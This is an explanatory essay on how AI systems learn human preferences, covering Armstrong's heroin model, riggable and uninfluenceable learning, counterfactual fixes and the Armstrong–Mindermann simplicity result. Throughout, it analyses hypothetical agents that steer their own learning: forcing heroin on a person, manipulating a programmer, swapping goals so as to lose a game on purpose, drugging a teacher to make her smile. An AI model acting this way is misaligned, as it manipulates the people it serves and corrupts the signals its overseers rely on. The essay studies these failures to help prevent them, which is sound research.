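One could object that no sensible prior should take such a preference seriously. A commenter on *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* suggested that heroin might as well replace the person with somebody else. The reply offered a formally identical example, in which someone who is given a single sock goes looking for another, though she would not have bothered if she had none. It would be silly for an AI to conclude that the first sock had destroyed her judgement. People distinguish the two cases by what they already know about socks and heroin, which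 the behaviour does not reveal.

Armstrong's answer refutes the claim that no consistent Bayesian agent could act this way. But it supports less than his original post said, because the AI in the heroin model cannot choose which utility function people will confirm. The AI accepts the only function that fits the facts, then picks between the two situations that function describes.

### Shah's estimator and controller

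The disagreement came up again in 2020, when Armstrong argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because nearly all the difficulty is in how to update it. He wrote that under the usual assumption that people are rational or noisily rational, drugging someone with heroin is an option for the AI and may well be the optimal policy.

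Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was then preparing a paper on assistance games, replied that this depends on what "optimal policy" means. He described a system with an *estimator* and a *controller*. The estimator updates its beliefs about the person's utility function by the Boltzmann rule and, at the end of an episode, estimates how much utility the episode produced. The controller has an accurate model of the world and acts to maximize that estimate. Shah agreed with Armstrong that the controller's best plan in this system is to push the estimator towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy, such as one in which the human loves heroin. This system is close to Taylor's reconstruction, with the controller as forecaster and the estimator as interpreter.

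He contrasted it with a single system. A designer writes an assistance game in which people are Boltzmann-rational, finds the optimal policy for that game and uses it in the real world, where people are not Boltzmann-rational. This could also go very badly. The machine might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it, see that she apparently loves it, and supply her with as much as it can. But it would not give her the first dose to bring about the conclusion that she loves it.

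Shah traced the difference to what each system maximises. The controller maximises utility as judged by the estimator's final beliefs, whereas an assistance game maximises expected utility under the prior. In Taylor's example, a designer simulates 1,000 people, of whom 400 like heroin and 600 dislike it, and all of them say yes to heroin once they have had some. If the designer scores each person by the utility function assigned in the simulation, a policy of dosing everybody scores −1,000, whatever people say afterwards. If the estimator instead judges each case from what the person says afterwards, the same policy scores about 2,300. A designer can use the first method only in a simulation, because nobody knows real people's utility functions.

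Shah added that the controller can fool the estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the controller has information that the estimator lacks. Optimising for expected utility under the prior is roughly like training the two together, so at the optimum the controller has no private information to exploit.

Armstrong's response, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, keeps the estimator and the controller but gives them the same knowledge. Both learn that a person normally says no if she is asked about heroin at the start, and yes if she is given heroin and then asked. Both now need a utility function that accounts for these facts. One such function assigns value to going without heroin if the AI asks first, and to heroin if the AI forces it on her first. Once the estimator finds this function plausible, it and the controller agree, without either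 tricking the other, that forcing heroin on her is the best policy.

He also argued that such functions are too ordinary to exclude. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. One can describe this as a compound preference or as a simple wish not to be hungry, and the behaviour is the same either way. Similarly, a patient may want an operation only if she has consented to it. An AI that knows the operation would help her then has a reason to talk her into consenting. It may be serving her real wishes, even though it appears to be steering the answer to its own question.

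Armstrong went further and wrote that being Bayesian makes matters worse. This is true of an agent that assumes people are rational, or rational with noise, both before and after someone forces a drug on them. Armstrong argued that a cruder learner could ignore what people do after a forced dose, while a Bayesian agent has to explain that behaviour as soon as it learns of it, even if it never sees anyone take a forced dose. This overstates the case, because a Bayesian agent that uses the corrected response model μ′ draws no conclusions from that behaviour either.

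Shah replied that he had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, not that anyone who writes down such a game automatically gets a safe machine. Armstrong added a note to the post saying that he had misunderstood the claim. A bad prior or update rule can still produce bad behaviour, and Shah agreed that considering every possible utility function while assuming that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

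Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging when the prior and the updates concern things beyond the AI's influence, but he warned that many procedures only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI that starts at 50–50 between two utility functions and then adopts whichever one its programmer names has an incentive to manipulate the programmer. His summary of the formal work, *Learning and manipulating learning*, repeats the warning, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) sets out the conditions that distinguish safe procedures from unsafe ones.

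Short statements of the result can easily omit Shah's qualification. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote that assistance games resolve the incentives for deceptive behaviour that come with RLHF. This is consistent with Shah's argument as a claim about optimal play inside the game. How far it applies to real users depends on how well the game models them, and the paper lists accurate modelling of users among the difficulties of applying assistance games to complex settings.

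### Which repair fits which failure

Taylor's two-model agent and the AI in the heroin model both give a person heroin that she does not want, but for different reasons.

| | Taylor's two-model agent | The AI in the heroin model |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes about her | She likes heroin or she doesn't, and her answers are 80 per cent reliable with or without the drug | She has always had a compound preference, and she acts on it rationally |
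| What it predicts after a dose | Its forecaster is certain of a yes; its response model gives yes a probability of 0.44 | She will strongly seek heroin, with certainty |
| What it expects to happen to its own estimate | The probability that she likes heroin will rise from 0.40 to 0.73 | No change |
| Why it gives her heroin | Her answer will lead it to value the result more highly | It already believes that force is better for her, by 2 to 1 |
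| What would repair it | One model for prediction and interpretation, or a ban on actions where the two disagree | A response model that allows for heroin overriding her motives |

Everitt and Hutter's rule and Shah's advice to optimise under the prior both address the two-model agent. Neither helps with the AI in the heroin model, because its forecasts and interpretations already match and it already maximises expected utility under its own beliefs.

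A designer who tries to repair the two-model agent can also accidentally turn it into the other agent. The forecaster predicts that people on heroin always say yes, and the designer has to make the interpretation consistent with this prediction. The designer could change the response model so that a person on heroin says yes regardless of what she wants. Her answer is then no evidence of what she wants, so the probability that she likes heroin stays at 0.40, and giving it to her scores −1 again. The designer could instead assume that people's answers are always accurate and add compound utility functions until one fits. If people who have not had heroin say no, the only function left is the one under which she likes heroin once she has had it, and giving it to her scores 5. Both resulting agents are consistent and predict a yes after heroin equally well.

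## Formal tests for steering one's own learning, and why this agent passes them

A designer choosing between those two response models might want a formal test that accepts one and rejects the other. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which Armstrong wrote with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, gives two conditions that an agent's learning should meet to prevent the agent from steering it. Agents that fail these conditions misbehave in several ways, both in theory and in small experiments. The AI in the heroin model meets both conditions but still forces heroin on the person.

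### A child who asks a parent for advice

In this setting, an agent learns its utility function while already acting on it. On each of a fixed number of turns, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, H. An environment, e, gives the probability of each observation after any action and any earlier record. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it assigns each one a probability, P(e).

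A *learning process*, ρ, is any rule that assigns probabilities to utility functions once the history is complete, written ρ(U | H). The definition is very loose. An AI that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and then takes the word it reads there as its instructions has a learning process in this sense, as *Learning and manipulating learning* points out. The agent chooses a policy π, a complete plan of action, and scores it by the utility functions it will have at the end:

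V(π) = Σ_H P(H | π) Σ_U ρ(U | H) U(H)

H appears twice in the inner sum, so an action can raise the score by improving the outcome or by changing the utility function used to evaluate it.

The paper's running example is a child who cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". There are four environments, e_BB, e_BD, e_DB and e_DD, where the first letter is what the mother would answer and the second is what the father would.

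### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it consists of finding out facts about the environment. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, describes the idea as learning whose outcome depends only on some outside fact that the agent has no control over. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities to utility functions in each environment, such that for every history

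ρ(U | H) = Σ_e η(U | e) P(e | H)

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about e. They cannot affect e itself, and η takes no account of them.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition, under which the agent cannot shift the result on average. Let Ū(H) be the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by ρ(U | H). The process is unriggable if

Σ_H P(H | π) Ū(H)

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true from any point partway through a history. This is conservation of expected evidence, restated for utility functions. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the expected value of P(e | H) is P(e) under any policy. A process that fails the condition is *riggable*.

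The child's rule of believing whichever parent it asks can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

Suppose the child is sure that the parents agree, and gives e_BB and e_DD a probability of ½ each. The rule is then uninfluenceable, because η assigns banking to e_BB and medicine to e_DD, and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

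If the child instead thinks all four environments are equally likely, each parent has a ½ chance of answering "banker". The child expects to score 5.5 whichever parent it asks, and the rule is unriggable. But no η can reproduce the rule. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is certain of banking, and the environment could be e_BB or e_BD, so η would have to assign banking to both. If it asks its father and hears "doctor", it is certain of medicine, and the environment could be e_BD or e_DD, so η would have to assign medicine to both. These requirements conflict in e_BD, where the child's career depends on which parent it asks.

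A child who is certain of e_BD knows in advance what each parent will answer. It scores 10 by asking its mother and 1 by asking its father. The rule is riggable because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing unriggable learning to a treatment whose average effect is zero, and uninfluenceable learning to one that has no effect on any individual. With four equally likely environments, switching from the mother to the father turns a banker into a doctor in e_BD and a doctor into a banker in e_DB, and these effects cancel out.

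### What goes wrong when learning fails the tests

Suppose the child is certain of e_BD, and asking the mother now loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking her is worse under both utility functions, since it lowers the child's score from 10 to 9 as a banker and would lower it from 1 to 0 as a doctor.

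Armstrong and his co-authors say that such a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty*, meaning that some other policy is sure to do better according to every utility function the process could settle on. An agent with unriggable learning never does this when it maximises V (Proposition 6). A process is riggable exactly when someone could replace its utility functions with others, preserving weighted averages and the rule for choosing among them, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty (Theorem 7). A riggable agent may therefore behave sensibly with its present utility functions, but it would sacrifice reward with certainty under some others.

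Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong if it is influenceable. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play in a game of chess. If it plays white, its goal is for white to win, and if it plays black, its goal is for white not to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without affecting which colour it gets. Each goal has a probability of ½ with or without the swap, so the learning is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

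Theorem 4 shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives every observation the same probability as the original and leads to the same average utility function after every history. Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains the theorem with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits until the child has chosen a parent to ask, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. A child who thinks all four environments equally likely could not tell this world from the ordinary one, since either parent says "banker" half the time in both. But in the ghost's world, the child is learning the ghost's opinion, which it cannot influence.

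The original paper avoids the ghost by keeping the four environments and changing their utility functions. It assigns 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to e_BB, 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker to e_DD, and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor to each of the two mixed environments. After the mother says "banker", the average over e_BB and e_BD is exactly the banker function, as it should be. The learning is now uninfluenceable, but it relies on some utility functions that nobody had proposed.

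The two worlds give different results once the child can gather more information. If it finds its mother's diary and becomes 90 per cent sure that she would say "banker", asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the learning has become riggable. A diary belonging to the ghost would change the value of asking either parent by the same amount. Armstrong concludes that unriggable but influenceable learning is unstable, because it depends on a coincidence of probabilities that new information tends to upset.

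The average utility function is the same after every history, so the best policy is too. Suppose a ghost decides in advance whether white ought to win the agent's chess game, and then controls the coin that assigns colours. If white ought to win, the coin gives the agent white when it leaves the goals alone and black when it swaps them. If white ought not to win, the coin does the reverse. Each colour still comes up half the time, and the agent's learning is now uninfluenceable, because it is learning a fixed fact about the world. But the agent still swaps the goals, because swapping ensures that it always plays the side that ought to lose, and it then deliberately loses every game.

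### The experiments

Armstrong and his co-authors tested the parent example on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope one square south, its father one square west and its mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer is final. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly divided between the two utility functions.

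The researchers compared this ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose utility function is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to its mother. Both used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much utility each action yields in each situation. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up and treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
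|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on which career is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

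In the first case, the ordinary agent knows what its mother would say, but it can only become a banker if she actually answers, so it takes four extra turns to ask her. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second case, the ordinary agent knows that either parent would make it a doctor, so it avoids asking. While it stays undecided, it values the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, although the correct utility function gives it nothing for the money. This process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can choose whether to hear from them.

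In the third case, which is unriggable, the father is nearer, so the agent asks him and saves two turns. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

These figures follow from the layout of the grid and could be worked out by hand. The experiments also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the pathological policies by itself. The "true" scores depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the researchers had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's 5.2 in the third case would also have been its true score.

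### Why the heroin model passes

In the heroin model, an environment pairs what the person would do after a forced dose with what she would do if the AI left her alone. Because the AI assumes she is rational, it matches each of the 25 pairs with one utility function. This matching is a rule η of the kind the definition requires.

The AI has no control over which pair it faces. Before the AI did anything, she was already someone who would crave heroin after a forced dose, and that stays true if the AI never gives her one. The AI's learning is therefore uninfluenceable, and so also unriggable. Unlike the child's rule, it passes whatever probabilities the AI starts with.

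The definition depends only on whether the agent can change a fact, not on whether the fact is relevant to her wishes. It therefore doesn't exclude a craving the drug would create, even though that is hardly a fact about what she wants.

We can infer little about an agent's conduct from this result, as a cruder AI shows. Suppose the AI considers only the five simple utility functions and takes her behavior at face value. If it forces the dose, it sees her desperately seek more and adopts U(++). If it leaves her alone, it sees her avoid heroin and adopts U(-). The AI can therefore choose its goal through its action, like the child who knows both parents' answers.

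| | The crude AI | The AI in the heroin model |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion if it forces the dose | U(++) | U(++,-) |
| Conclusion if it leaves her alone | U(-) | U(++,-) |
| Score of forcing the dose | 2 | 2 |
| Score of leaving her alone | 1 | 1 |
| Its learning | Riggable | Uninfluenceable |

Both agents force heroin on her, for the same score. No observer could tell from their behaviour which one had rigged its learning.

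The same trick works for any riggable agent. If its learning process is ρ, we can define a single utility function that gives each history H the value Σ_U ρ(U | H) U(H). An agent that is certain of this function from the start has nothing left to learn, so its learning is trivially uninfluenceable, yet it behaves exactly as the riggable agent does. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that one cannot tell from this combined function whether the original process was riggable. They write that this is why they assess the learning process and not whether the agent's behaviour is flawed.

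A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* considered this a serious weakness, and gave the example of an agent that is certain, whatever happens, that its utility is the amount its human teacher smiles. Its learning is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter proposed adding constraints to separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The heroin case is harder to dismiss as a badly chosen goal, because its AI starts out 90 per cent sure that heroin is bad for the user and revises that belief in response to evidence.

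The post has an example closer to this. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask one of two guards, one of whom always lies. If it picks a guard at random and believes the answer, its learning is sound by the formal standard, even if it picks the liar. When the guard says "cake", the AI has learned something real, that either the guard is honest and people prefer cake or the guard is lying and they prefer death. If the AI instead decides to believe only the honest guard, and only once it is certain which one that is, its learning is riggable. An AI that finds death easier to provide can stop investigating just before it becomes certain, and never have to accept the answer "cake".

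Meeting the condition does achieve something. When learning is uninfluenceable, Bayes' theorem allows the agent's score to be rewritten as

V(π) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_U η(U | e) Σ_H P(H | e, π) U(H)

The policy now affects the outcome but not the utility function used to evaluate it. The resulting objective is the expected utility under the agent's starting beliefs, which Shah recommended maximising. The agent has no reason to steer its own learning if η is right, but a wrong η makes it pursue the wrong goal with no sign of manipulation in its reasoning.

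The condition does not distinguish these cases. The correct response model μ′, under which heroin overrides the person's motives, also yields a rule η, which gives U(-) most of the probability for the same pair of dispositions, and both rules satisfy the condition. Proposition 6 doesn't rule out forcing the dose either. It excludes only policies that are worse by every candidate utility function, and forcing is better by U(++,-), although it is certain to be worse by the person's real utility function, U(-), at −1 against 1.

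Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to analyse the same kind of design, which they call direct learning. They count CIRL as an instance. In their diagram, the person's real utility function is hidden and the agent cannot influence it, but the agent learns about it from data the person provides. They show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence those data is to make them more informative. The heroin AI fits this description, since it doesn't need her craving as evidence and gives her the dose because it values the dose on her behalf. They note that even a purely informational motive can be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to find out what she wants.

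Everitt and his co-authors also identify the response model, which the designer has to supply, as the weak point. The usual Boltzmann model does not describe data that the agent has tampered with, because it assumes that a person's responses are approximately rational, and corrupted responses need not be.

### Learning what would have happened otherwise

Armstrong and his co-authors propose a general way of making a learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, and the agent adopts whatever utility function it would have learned by following it:

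η₀(U | e) = Σ_H P(H | π₀, e) ρ(U | H)

They illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has to discover a fixed fact, but if it is told to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own instructions. The fix is to tell the agent to maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

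Applying this to the heroin model takes some care, because the AI's learning is already uninfluenceable. If the AI first learns both of her responses and then works out what it would have concluded had it left her alone, it still gets U(++,-), because it already knew about the craving. The repair then changes nothing. For the repair to help, ρ must be the learning process the AI started with, applied only to what she does under the default policy. The AI may use its knowledge of the craving to predict what a forced dose would do, but not as evidence of what she wants.

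With not-F as the default, the evidence is that she mildly avoids heroin when left alone. Starting from its original prior, the AI reaches the same scores as it would with the correct response model, and it leaves her alone. It still wrongly assumes that she is rational after a forced dose, but the repair applies the assumption of rationality only to her behaviour when left alone, where μ and μ′ agree.

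If the designer makes F the default instead, the evidence is that she desperately seeks heroin after a forced dose. Forcing the dose then scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 0, so the AI forces heroin on her, and its learning is still uninfluenceable.

So the result depends on the designer's choice of default, and the formula doesn't determine which default to use. For heroin, leaving people alone seems the obvious choice. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and says, correctly, that she would not enjoy them. The AI knows that if she tried them a few times, they would become her favourite food. Most people would let it encourage her gently. But if it learns her tastes only from what she does when left alone, it concludes that she dislikes strawberries and has no reason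 to mention them. The pattern of behaviour is the same as with heroin, so a designer who wants a different default for strawberries has already decided which changes of taste to respect. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind the AI was supposed to do without.

Everitt and his co-authors see an advantage in the counterfactual approach when the person updates the agent's utility function directly, for instance by giving it instructions. The agent can then predict which instructions she would have given under a safe default policy, and the designer doesn't have to specify how her words depend on her wishes. This works only if the causes of her instructions are stable and learnable, and work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. In the heroin model she gives no instructions, so the AI has to interpret her behaviour, and for that it needs a response model that is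 accurate for people who have been left alone.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* notes another drawback of uninfluenceable learning, however the designer achieves it. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent also ignores instructions it would not have received under the default policy. If the default is to do nothing, the agent ignores any complaint about something it has done.

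## Why more observation does not correct the mistake

All the repairs so far leave the response model to the designer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the AI cannot work it out for itself by watching people for longer and in more situations. Their agent knows in advance what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing, yet the agent still can't tell what she wants.

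### What more observation does settle

Some of the ambiguity in preferences does disappear with more data. Suppose the AI knows that a person follows the Boltzmann rule, and knows her β. Her choices then reveal how much better one action is for her than another in the same state, but not how good either of them is. In a world with ten states and three actions, her behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, two for each state, while her utility function has 30 unknown values. As Rawat and Rust explain, if U fits her behaviour, then so does

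U′(s, h) = U(s, h) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, h) g(s′) − g(s)

for any function g of the state. It is as though she paid a fee of g(s) in each state and received g(s′), discounted, for moving on to the next. Over time the fees and receipts cancel, except for the first fee, which she pays whatever she does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that this is the only ambiguity left when the transition rule and the discount factor are known.

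Economists usually infer a utility function from behaviour by assuming that they know the value of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly and may mispredict what people do when their circumstances change. A better remedy is to observe the same person in a second environment. If her actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments, her behaviour in both determines her utility function up to a constant.

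But this remedy takes the response model for granted, and the AI learns less under weaker assumptions about the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who is still learning, and assume only that her average loss from not yet knowing what is best shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour then reveals only which action she prefers in each state, because it need not show how she ranks the others. Armstrong and Mindermann drop even the assumption that this loss shrinks.

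### Every utility function fits

Let b be the person's complete policy, which assigns an action to every state. A planner p takes a utility function U and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, U) is *compatible* with her behaviour if p(U) = b. The AI is given b and has to find the right pair.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, every utility function belongs to some compatible pair. Given any U, let p be the planner that returns b for every utility function. Then p(U) = b, so p and U form a compatible pair.

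In the heroin model, this means that all 25 utility functions remain possible. For example, she might have U(++), and love heroin in all circumstances, but have a planner that makes her foolishly avoid it until somebody gives her some. A Bayesian agent runs into the same difficulty when it tries to calculate how probable her behaviour is under a given U:

P(b | U) = Σ_p P(b | U, p) P(p)

The sum cannot be computed until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

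An agent can try to limit the damage by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under every utility function. If Reg(π, U) is the regret of a policy π measured by U, then for every π

max_U Reg(π, U) ≥ ½ max_{π′, U} Reg(π′, U)

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. One of the paper's examples is an assistance-game agent that systematically misreads one of its supervisor's actions. The bound means that under some utility function, π's regret is at least half the largest possible regret. If U is the utility function under which the largest regret occurs, whatever π gains under U it loses under −U. Its regrets under the two functions therefore add up to at least that maximum, so one of them must be at least half of it.

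The largest possible loss in the heroin model is 4, which occurs when the AI forces heroin on someone with U(--) or withholds it from someone with U(++). An AI that decides by coin toss loses 2 on average in both cases, and its average loss is never higher, so it meets the bound exactly. The bound covers only the worst case, so an AI with good reason to consider most of these utility functions far-fetched could do much better.

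### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem and usually solve it by preferring simple theories. Every sunrise so far is compatible with a law under which the sun stops rising tomorrow, but that law is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit a person's behaviour.

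| Planner | Utility function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns b whatever the utility function | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

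An AI that adopted the first pair would have no reason to do anything for her. An AI that adopted the third would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do. Rawat and Rust describe an econometric model similar to the second pair. It sets the utility of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, so it fits any behaviour perfectly.

None of these absurd pairs needs a much longer program than the shortest compatible pair. A program for any compatible pair, however sensible, becomes a program for b with one short extra instruction to run the planner on the utility function. Each absurd pair is in turn a short addition to a program for b. Negating a pair also adds little length. If −p is the planner that does with U what p does with −U, then (−p, −U) produces the same behaviour as (p, U) and has about the same length. Simplicity therefore hardly helps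 the AI tell what she wants from the exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair very long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to *c-reasonable* languages, in which converting any pair into one of the absurd pairs, or into its own negation, adds at most c to the program's length. Ordinary languages should qualify with a small c, because finding the largest of several numbers takes only a short loop. Nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable, but a designer who picks a language because it makes the true pair short must already know which pair is true.

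The size of c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability. A pair ten bits longer than the simplest is about a thousand times less probable. So although the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length, they are more probable than the true pair only if the true pair is well above that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture.

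The paper's main argument is that a true pair has to include an exact account of human bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to give the size of this effect for every product and person, while in the absurd pairs the person being observed makes either no mistakes or only mistakes. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, between people, and in the same person over time. A pair that matches a particular set of judgements therefore contains information about the judge, which the observed person's behaviour does not provide.

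One critic replied that the argument shows only that the true pair is complex, but it needs to show that the pair is more complex than the behaviour. If people act as they do because they have wishes and plan how to fulfil them, the shortest program for their behaviour may well compute it from the true pair, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. The critic added that the argument would also undermine physics, since a law that lists every event in history fits the evidence as well as the real laws do. Armstrong answered that the true pair yields a detailed table of biases as well as the behaviour, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive that table from the behaviour. This is some evidence for the conjecture but does not prove it.

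The result about negation does not depend on the conjecture. The comparison with physics also fails here. It hardly matters whether physicists use a law or a doubly negated version of it, because both make the same predictions, but an AI that adopts −U in place of U will work against the person it is meant to serve.

Other measures of simplicity work no better. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner runs about as fast as b. A designer could exclude all three absurd pairs by requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex. But one can then divide the possible situations into two sets and use one absurd pair for each. Armstrong thought that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three pairs, but that others nearly as bad would remain.

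Listening to what people say about themselves would not by itself correct the mistake, because speaking is behaviour and b already includes everything a person would say. Suppose someone says that she ought to be exercising instead of watching television. She seems to have told the AI both what she wants and where she goes wrong, but the indifferent planner would produce those words too, so the AI needs some further reason to treat them as true.

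### The same odds after a thousand observations

The heroin model contains a small version of this problem. As described earlier, μ with U(++,-) and μ′ with U(-) both predict the person's responses perfectly, so observing those responses does not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

Suppose the AI spreads its belief over both response models, giving μ′ a prior probability of 0.5 per cent, and keeps its earlier prior over utility functions. The odds of μ with U(++,-) against μ′ with U(-) are

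(0.995 × 0.1/23) / (0.005 × 0.45) ≈ 1.9

They are 1.9 before the AI learns anything about her, and still 1.9 after it has watched her respond the same way a thousand times. As calculated earlier, a 0.5 per cent prior for μ′ is enough to protect her, but the protection comes from the AI's initial belief that U(++,-) is about a hundred times rarer than U(-).

How much the AI learns from watching more people depends on whether it assumes their tastes are related. If it treats each person's utility function as an independent draw from its prior, observing three people with the heroin pattern favours μ′ over μ by a factor of more than a million. But people have many tastes in common. If the AI assumes that everybody shares one utility function, observing the first person favours μ′ by a factor of 107.5 and observing the rest adds nothing, because both response models then predict that they will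 behave as she did. In either case, the evidence against μ is only as strong as the AI's prior belief that such tastes are unusual.

### Comparing a life with heroin to one without

Suppose the AI has somehow established that she is rational and has a compound utility function. As a commenter on *Heroin model* objected, her behaviour still cannot show whether she is better off with a forced dose or without one. Let I be 1 if the AI forces the dose and 0 if it does not, and suppose that U₁ fits her behaviour after a forced dose and U₀ fits it otherwise. Armstrong pointed out that the same behaviour then fits every function of the form

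I × (m₁U₁ + k₁) + (1 − I) × (m₀U₀ + k₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are any positive numbers and k₁ and k₀ are any numbers at all. Stretching the scale within a branch changes her behaviour no more than adding a constant does.

In the heroin model, subtracting more than 1 from the forced branch reverses the AI's decision. The table compares the original function with one in which k₁ is −2.

| Utility function | What she does after F | What she does after not-F | Score of F | Score of not-F | What the AI does |
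|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(++,-) | Strongly seeks heroin | Avoids heroin | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin on her |
| U(++,-) with 2 subtracted after F | Strongly seeks heroin | Avoids heroin | 0 | 1 | Leaves her alone |

Occasional errors in her choices would not help the AI choose between the rows. Under the Boltzmann rule, an added constant cancels out of the probabilities, and doubling m₁ has the same effect on her choices as doubling β. Watching her in another environment would not help either. A new environment helps by changing which states her actions lead to, but none of her actions in the heroin model lead from one branch to the other.

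An AI that is unsure of k₁ has to use its average value under the prior. The AI forces heroin on her if that average is above −1 and leaves her alone if it is below −1. Nothing she does in either case can change the average.

The original scores of 2 and 1 fix these constants on the assumption that the intensity of her behaviour matches the intensity of her preference. Armstrong did not defend this assumption when the commenter challenged it. A person with a broken leg looks for a doctor more urgently than she looked for anything the day before, but that doesn't mean breaking her leg was good for her.

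Armstrong also considered adjusting the constants so that both branches are worth about the same. This removes the AI's incentive to force the dose, but also its incentive to refrain, so a trivial side benefit could decide which it does.

### Banning compound utility functions

Forbidding the AI to consider compound utility functions, which cause the trouble, would also stop it from learning preferences that depend on circumstances such as hunger. Suppose the AI can consider only two hypotheses, that a person likes food or that she does not, and assumes that she acts on her preference 80 per cent of the time. She eats lunch at noon and refuses a second lunch at one. This has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 under either hypothesis, so even after a year of such days the AI would have learned nothing about whether to feed her.

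A wish not to be hungry is equivalent to the compound preference, so if the designer lets the AI consider that wish, the ban would exclude only one way of writing the preference down.

The heroin example can be redescribed in the same way. Suppose she simply wants to avoid withdrawal. She then has no use for heroin when left alone but seeks it desperately after a forced dose, as in the model. An AI that attributed this wish to her would have good reason not to give her the first dose. So a non-compound preference can also explain her behaviour, but it leads the AI to the opposite decision because it gives the forced branch a different value.

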